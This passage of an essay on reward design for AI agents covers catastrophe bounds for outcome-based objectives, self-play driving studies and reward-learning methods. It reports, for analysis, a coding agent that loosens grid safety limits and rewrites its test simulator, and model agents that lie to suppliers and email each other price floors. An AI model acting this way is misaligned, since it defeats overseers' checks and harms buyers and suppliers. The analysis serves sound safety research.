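Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call an objective consequentialist if it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them. Profit is one example. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing almost any fixed objective of this kind will cause a catastrophe, because the designer can't supply enough information to make the objective safe.

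In one example, a utility uses a coding agent to maintain the software that runs a power grid. The reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then rewrites the simulator so that the code still passes. The danger comes from the agent's skill, since an incompetent agent would be unlikely to get a change accepted.

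The main theorem gives a lower limit on how many bits of information the reward must contain about what the designer really wants:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

V is the lowest acceptable value, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1. v is roughly the value people get when a capable agent pursues an arbitrary goal, with an allowance for how much that value varies. p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the outcome most likely to be achievable. If p is small, most of the good outcomes a designer describes will be impossible, so the designer has to describe many alternatives.

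The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about the world, and never corrects it.
- The agent knows how the world works and finds the policy that scores highest.
- What people value tells you nothing about which outcomes the agent can reach.
- Knowing how good one outcome is tells you nothing about any other. A second theorem relaxes this by letting the agent treat groups of similar outcomes as equally good, but the groups still reveal nothing about each other.

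The conclusion that the required information is "prohibitive" also depends on the values of V, v and p. If V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the formula requires about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues get millions or billions of terabytes because they assume that picking out even one safe outcome takes terabytes. With V at 0.5, the formula gives one terabyte per outcome only if v is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. v could be that small for an agent able to rearrange the whole world, since almost every random arrangement would be fatal to people. For a truck with eight actions, safe arrival is a single group of outcomes that a good driver reaches on about 99% of trips, and a few bits would satisfy the formula.

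More hopefully, the paper also shows that even a little information about what the designer wants is enough for some reward to do better than an uninformed policy, provided that the agent's ability to optimise is limited by the right amount. Early stopping or a penalty for departing from a trusted policy can set that limit. Marklund and colleagues also suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want while it works. Their theorem doesn't apply to such an agent, and they leave open whether it would be safe.

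### Putting a price on the harm

The reply that stays closest to the idea of an economic objective is that these agents pursued the wrong profit, one that left out what buyers and suppliers lost. If the reward subtracted those losses, cheating would no longer be profitable. For Calvano's sellers, a reward that included buyers' losses would be higher at the competitive price than at 1.77, because at 1.77 buyers lose 0.07 more than the sellers gain.

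But no seller would choose that reward, because an agent that counted buyers' gains in full would sell at cost and earn nothing. A regulator would have to impose the charge and would need to know the competitive price.

It is harder to set a penalty for lies because most of them go unnoticed. If Opus 5.5 bought 200 sodas at the invented price, it would save 35 cents on each, or $70 in total. If suppliers caught one such lie in 20, the penalty would have to exceed $1,400 to make lying unprofitable on average. A penalty that applies only when someone notices also rewards the agent for hiding the lie better. In training, a designer can avoid this by checking every email against the agent's records, as Andon Labs did after the event.

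### Forbidding it

A rule avoids having to put a price on unwanted behaviour, but someone has to anticipate the behaviour and be able to recognise it. When Andon Labs let agents run real businesses, it banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds, and both rules are simple to state and check.

An instruction is a weak rule, as El and Zou found when they told their models to be truthful. Software that automatically pays every valid refund would be much stronger, because the agent couldn't withhold one. A filter that blocked emails to competitors about prices would have stopped the vending cartels, but not Calvano's agents, which sent no messages. For agents like these, a regulator could require pricing software to calculate what untried prices would have earned, since agents that learned this way competed. The proof that prices can rise without threats suggests that no single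 such requirement would be enough.

### Relying on law and liability

The law already forbids fraud and price-fixing, and a company that has to pay damages has a reason to restrain its agents. This works only if the victim finds out, a court can hold someone responsible, and the damages affect the people who design the reward. The operator may bear little of the harm, as in the earlier example of the owner's share of a truck's insurance claim.

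Silent price coordination fails the second of these conditions in the United States. *Learning to Charge More* explains that US law treats collusion as an agreement, so sellers whose software reaches high prices independently are generally acting legally. In the cases that have reached court, people had agreed first. In one, poster sellers on Amazon agreed to fix prices and then wrote software to do it. The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed that courts instead look for pricing strategies that reward high prices and punish low ones. Sellers that get stuck at high prices without punishing anyone would also pass that test.

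The vending machine cartels would be easier to prosecute because the models wrote down the price floor and emailed it to each other. A company that deploys such an agent should keep the agent's emails and reasoning and have someone read a sample. Courts would still have to decide whether an agreement between two programs counts as an agreement between their owners.

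## Checking whether behaviour matches what people expect

A truck can obey the law, make a profit and never crash, yet still drive in ways that startle people nearby. Pathare and colleagues suggest that realistic rewards may bring policies closer to human expectations. They could mean that the haulier would approve of the driving, that other drivers could predict it, or that the people it affects would accept it.

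A policy can meet one of these standards and fail another. A truck that always forces its way into small gaps is easy to predict and may suit the haulier, but other drivers will resent it. A car that stops for only some of the pedestrians waiting at a crossing pleases those it stops for, but no pedestrian can tell in advance whether it will stop.

### An experiment that would test the claim

Neither the truck study nor the crawling agent is evidence against the claim, because the study had no human judges and the agent had failed to learn from its reward.

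A fair test needs two agents that drive about equally well, one trained on realistic prices and one on a proxy. Otherwise people would prefer the more competent driver. The closest pair in the study, one trained on the speed-based reward and the other on 36 times the real payment, drove at almost the same average speed. People watching them might not notice any difference, and the inflated payment isn't a realistic price. Researchers would first have to train an agent that delivers reliably at the real prices.

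Researchers could put two agents in the same traffic, one trained on realistic prices and the other on a simplified proxy reward, and show recordings of their trips to different groups without revealing which agent was driving. Fleet managers would choose the better of two trips. Drivers would watch footage filmed from a neighbouring car, stopped just before the truck acted, and predict what it would do. Drivers and residents would also say whether they would accept such trucks on their own roads every day. The researchers would need about 200 independent judgements from each group to distinguish a 60% preference from an even split. If only the fleet managers preferred the agent trained on realistic prices, the claim that realistic objectives produce behaviour closer to what people expect would hold only for hauliers.

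### Comparing a reward's ranking with people's

A cheaper test compares the reward itself with people's judgements. The score that Muslimani and colleagues proposed for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, also allows for ties:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

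Here are four trips under the truck's two rewards, without discounting, and the order in which a haulier would probably rank them.

| Trip | Speed-based reward, points | Euro-based reward, euros | Haulier's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, at 22 m/s | 89 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Safe, at 11 m/s | 88.5 | −0.68 | 2 |
| Parked for the whole run | 0 | −6.94 | 3 |
| Crash halfway, at 22 m/s | 34 | −1,001 | 4 |

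The euro-based reward ranks all six pairs as the haulier does and scores 1. The speed-based reward gets one pair wrong and scores 0.67. On this small example, the realistic reward is closer to what a person wants, though the coefficient doesn't measure whether an agent will learn from that reward.

The result also depends on who does the ranking. A motorist stuck behind the truck might prefer it to stay in the depot than drive at 11 metres per second. For that motorist, the euro-based reward also scores 0.67. A designer should therefore calculate the coefficient separately for each group instead of averaging their rankings.

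The user studies so far don't establish how well the coefficient captures human views. In the first study, the coefficient helped practitioners choose between rewards, but the "expert" ranking they had to match came from the task's own performance measure, not from a person. In that task, scores based on 12 varied runs closely tracked scores based on 1,200, so people may not have to rank many runs.

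In a follow-up that used real human judgements, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. The judgements came from one of the researchers, who had watched 148 pairs of clips and picked the better landing in each. Agents trained on rewards from practitioners who had seen the coefficient landed on the target pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on rewards from those who had not. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of that gain is very uncertain. Even with the coefficient, practitioners adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

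### Cars that learned from copies of themselves

People on the road rely on conventions, and a reward may not favour one convention over another. Suppose a car on a main road and a car on a side road reach a junction at the same moment. A crash costs 1,000 euros, and waiting seven seconds costs about 10 cents of a driver's time. The pair loses the same 10 cents whether the side-road car always waits or the main-road car always does, but people expect the side-road car to wait.

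Checking this matters most in self-play, where an agent trains in traffic made up of copies of itself. The copies can settle on any convention that works among themselves. Sisask et al. saw this happen on a simulated map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use their cars. They did not penalise the cars for ignoring the lines where side-road traffic should give way, then staged 63 encounters at junctions and roundabouts. No cars collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road, so a local driver who expected the side-road car to wait would often be wrong. Hiding the lines from the cars changed the outcome in only one encounter.

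The cars were just as hard to predict at crossings. The car stopped in 39% of the tests where a pedestrian was waiting to cross. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of tests, drove behind them in 71% and in front of them in 15%. The reward included a penalty for collisions but nothing about giving way to pedestrians.

Self-play can produce more familiar driving if the designer writes driving conventions into the reward. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving without human data. Besides rewarding arrival and penalising collisions and leaving the road, their reward function encourages staying near the middle of the lane, facing the right way and keeping moving, and penalises harsh acceleration, reversing and crossing the line at a red light. They describe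 the reward as minimal and the driving as naturalistic, but much of what looks human may come from these additional terms, which the designers chose because they know how people drive.

In a long simulation, the policy covered about 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for US drivers. Every simulated car ran the same policy, with its settings chosen for safety, so the figure measures how safely copies of the policy drive around each other. The policy also did well around cars controlled by a simple driving model. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes based on real traffic, and the researchers judged only five of them to be avoidable and the policy's fault.

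### Likeness to recorded driving

The same study used a benchmark from Waymo, the robotaxi company, to measure how humanlike the driving was. The software receives about one second of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight. The benchmark then uses these simulations to estimate how probable the real drivers' behaviour was, including their speeds and distances.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions | Overall |
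|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles that never move | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Self-play policy | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Best competing method | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Recorded human driving | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

The policy scores 0.62 overall, only about halfway between a car that stands still (0.50) and a human driver (0.72). Its speeds are much less humanlike than its low collision rate suggests.

How closely a car's driving matches recorded human driving is evidence about whether people can predict what the car will do, since they are used to how other people drive. It is weaker evidence that they would approve, because many drivers speed and follow too closely, and a car that copied them would score well on this measure.

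### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, took driving conventions from recordings of human drivers instead of writing them into the reward. Their reward consists only of 1 point for reaching the goal and a deduction of 1 for a collision or leaving the road. With that reward alone, a car could learn to drive backwards or on the wrong side of the road.

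The researchers first trained a small network to imitate recorded driving, then trained the car in self-play with a penalty for acting very differently from that network in the same situation. They tested the car among recorded traffic in 10,000 new nine-second scenes.

| Recorded driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
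| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Using half an hour of recordings cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but the car left the road more often, so the share of clean trips barely changed. The at-fault collision rate was still 0.7% per scene, or about one every 21 minutes of driving. The recorded cars can't brake or swerve to avoid the car, so the test is harsher than real traffic in that respect. The test also can't show how people would respond to the car.

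The recordings also come from the data-collecting vehicles, not the drivers around them, so the car learned from a narrow sample. *SPACeR* (2025) describes how *Human-regularized PPO* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) had already used a small set of recordings in this way. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that such a penalty ties the car to the recorded driving and keeps it from exploring other ways to drive. That is a real drawback when the recorded drivers drive badly, but when the aim is to make the car predictable to other people, the penalty is meant to keep it close to familiar driving.

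### Asking the people affected

None of these driving studies asked passengers or other road users what they thought of the driving. Recordings and simulated collisions can't replace their answers, because people may dislike driving that is both safe and familiar.

A survey of passengers alone would miss the people with the strongest objections, such as cyclists the car passes too closely. A company could interview people who live and cycle along its routes, before and after a change in driving style, and compare their answers with those of people in areas where the style stayed the same. Counting complaints is less reliable, since complaints may rise because more cars are on the road.

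If people find a company's robotaxis more assertive than before, that doesn't show that the company changed the reward. Like the policy in the second truck study, the one that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained takes its reward weights as an input, so a company could make a car that uses such a policy more aggressive without retraining it. New maps, sensors or hand-written rules could also change the driving.

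### Learning the reward from people

A designer who trusts neither prices nor proxies can try to learn the reward from people's choices. The usual method shows someone two trips and assumes that they are more likely to choose the one with the higher return:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

R is the return under the learned reward. If trip A scores one point more than trip B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward until the formula's predictions fit people's choices.

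Muslimani and colleagues (2026) instead trained rewards to maximise a smooth version of the alignment coefficient. For the lunar lander, agents trained on a reward learned from the 148 human choices hit the pad 70% of the time, about as often as agents trained with weights that practitioners had tuned using the coefficient. Agents trained on the task's standard reward always hit it. In a task where a simulated robot hops forward, rewards learned from people's ratings led to an average score of 1,011, compared with 2,540 for the real reward. Learning a reward from people may therefore give worse results when a designer can write down a good one.

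The researchers also taught cars in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 to drive aggressively or timidly. The labels came from counts of behaviour such as collisions and leaving the track, not from people's opinions. The learned aggressive reward had almost no penalty for collisions. Cars trained on it hit others more often than cars trained on the standard reward, but did not finish significantly higher. Because the reward was a simple weighted sum, the designers could see why the cars collided more often, whereas a neural network would have hidden the low penalty.

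The method largely ignores raters' choices that the learned reward predicts very badly, which helps if someone clicked the wrong clip. But if most raters are motorists and a few are cyclists who object to close passes, it could treat the cyclists' choices as errors.

Learning a reward from demonstrations is difficult because many rewards can explain the same driving. Even a reward of zero for everything explains any driving, since every policy then scores equally well. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examines what happens when the demonstrators also disagree. If half the drivers push into a gap and half wait, the learned reward may arbitrarily favour one style or average the two. Averaging could produce a car that pulls out and then stops, which is worse than either style.

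Koev's solution is to let the designer choose how much the car should care about others. Psychologists express this trade-off as an angle: at 0 degrees only one's own outcome counts, at 45 degrees both count equally, and at 90 degrees only other people's outcomes count. If pulling out saves the car 3 seconds and costs the driver behind 4, the car should pull out when

3 cos α > 4 sin α

which holds for angles below about 37 degrees. The method learns how to drive from all the demonstrations and uses the designer's choice to decide between the styles. Koev tested it on grid worlds and a simulated junction, with artificial demonstrators, and found that it could steer the car towards the chosen style.

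Learning a reward therefore still requires value judgements, because somebody has to choose the angle or whose driving to record. People's choices can also be mistaken, as when merchants' overrides lowered profit. Amazon's routing contest rewarded routes that resembled those of experienced drivers, without establishing that the drivers' longer routes were better.

### When a price on breaking a rule is not enough

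Economists have long used agency theory to study whether an employer should pay for results or prescribe how to do the work. In *When Engineering Meets Economics*, Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser apply the theory to self-driving cars. They ask whether a designer can specify the right behaviour in advance and whether anyone can measure the result. Stopping at a stop sign is easy to specify, so they would prescribe it. Merging is hard to specify but easy to judge by its result, so they would reward the outcome. They describe reinforcement learning as a way to control outcomes and imitation as a way to control behaviour.

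An employee whose pay depends on avoiding accidents bears the risk of bad luck and will want higher wages in return. This is a standard argument against paying for results, but it doesn't apply to a trained agent, which needs no compensation for risk. Rare outcomes such as accidents are still hard for an agent to learn from, whereas checking whether a car stopped at a red light gives a result every time.

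Accident law also uses both approaches. Under strict liability, people pay for certain kinds of harm they cause, however careful they were, which works like a penalty in a reward function. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the law requires. Traffic law punishes running a red light even when nobody is hurt, because everyone else at the junction relies on the rule.

As with fines, a price protects that reliance only while breaking the rule costs more than it saves. Suppose the truck's reward charged 1 euro for running a red light. At 1.39 cents a second for the driver, and ignoring the risk of a crash, the truck would stop for lights that delayed it by up to 72 seconds and run longer ones. With the inflated payment and a discount factor of 0.99, each second of delay near the destination costs about 1 euro, so the truck would run any light there that delayed it by more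 than about a second. A designer who adjusted the payment to help the agent learn would also change whether it obeyed the law, perhaps without noticing.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran into the same problem and limited red lights in training to 10 seconds, so that cars given a substantial penalty for running them would never gain by doing so. The cars also waited at longer lights, which the researchers think is because the cars react only to the current situation. A car that could remember how long it had waited, or predict how much longer it would have to wait, might run the longer lights.

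A firm rule, such as the truck's lane-change filter, doesn't depend on the other prices, but it needs exceptions. Di and colleagues point out that a car might break a traffic law to avoid a crash, and that someone must then be able to explain and justify what it did. A designer could list these exceptions and have the software record each time it uses one.

Rules also need good definitions. In the Tartu study, the red-light penalty applied only when a car crossed the stop line in its own lane. In about 16% of the 110 violations the researchers watched, the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane. A filter that blocked cars from crossing the line would have had the same loophole. Sisask et al. suggest also penalising cars for driving through the junction while the light is red, which is closer to what people mean by the rule. They have not found a general way to calculate whether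 a car gave way. Without one, a designer can neither penalise failing to give way nor forbid it, so they suggest learning the behaviour from human driving.
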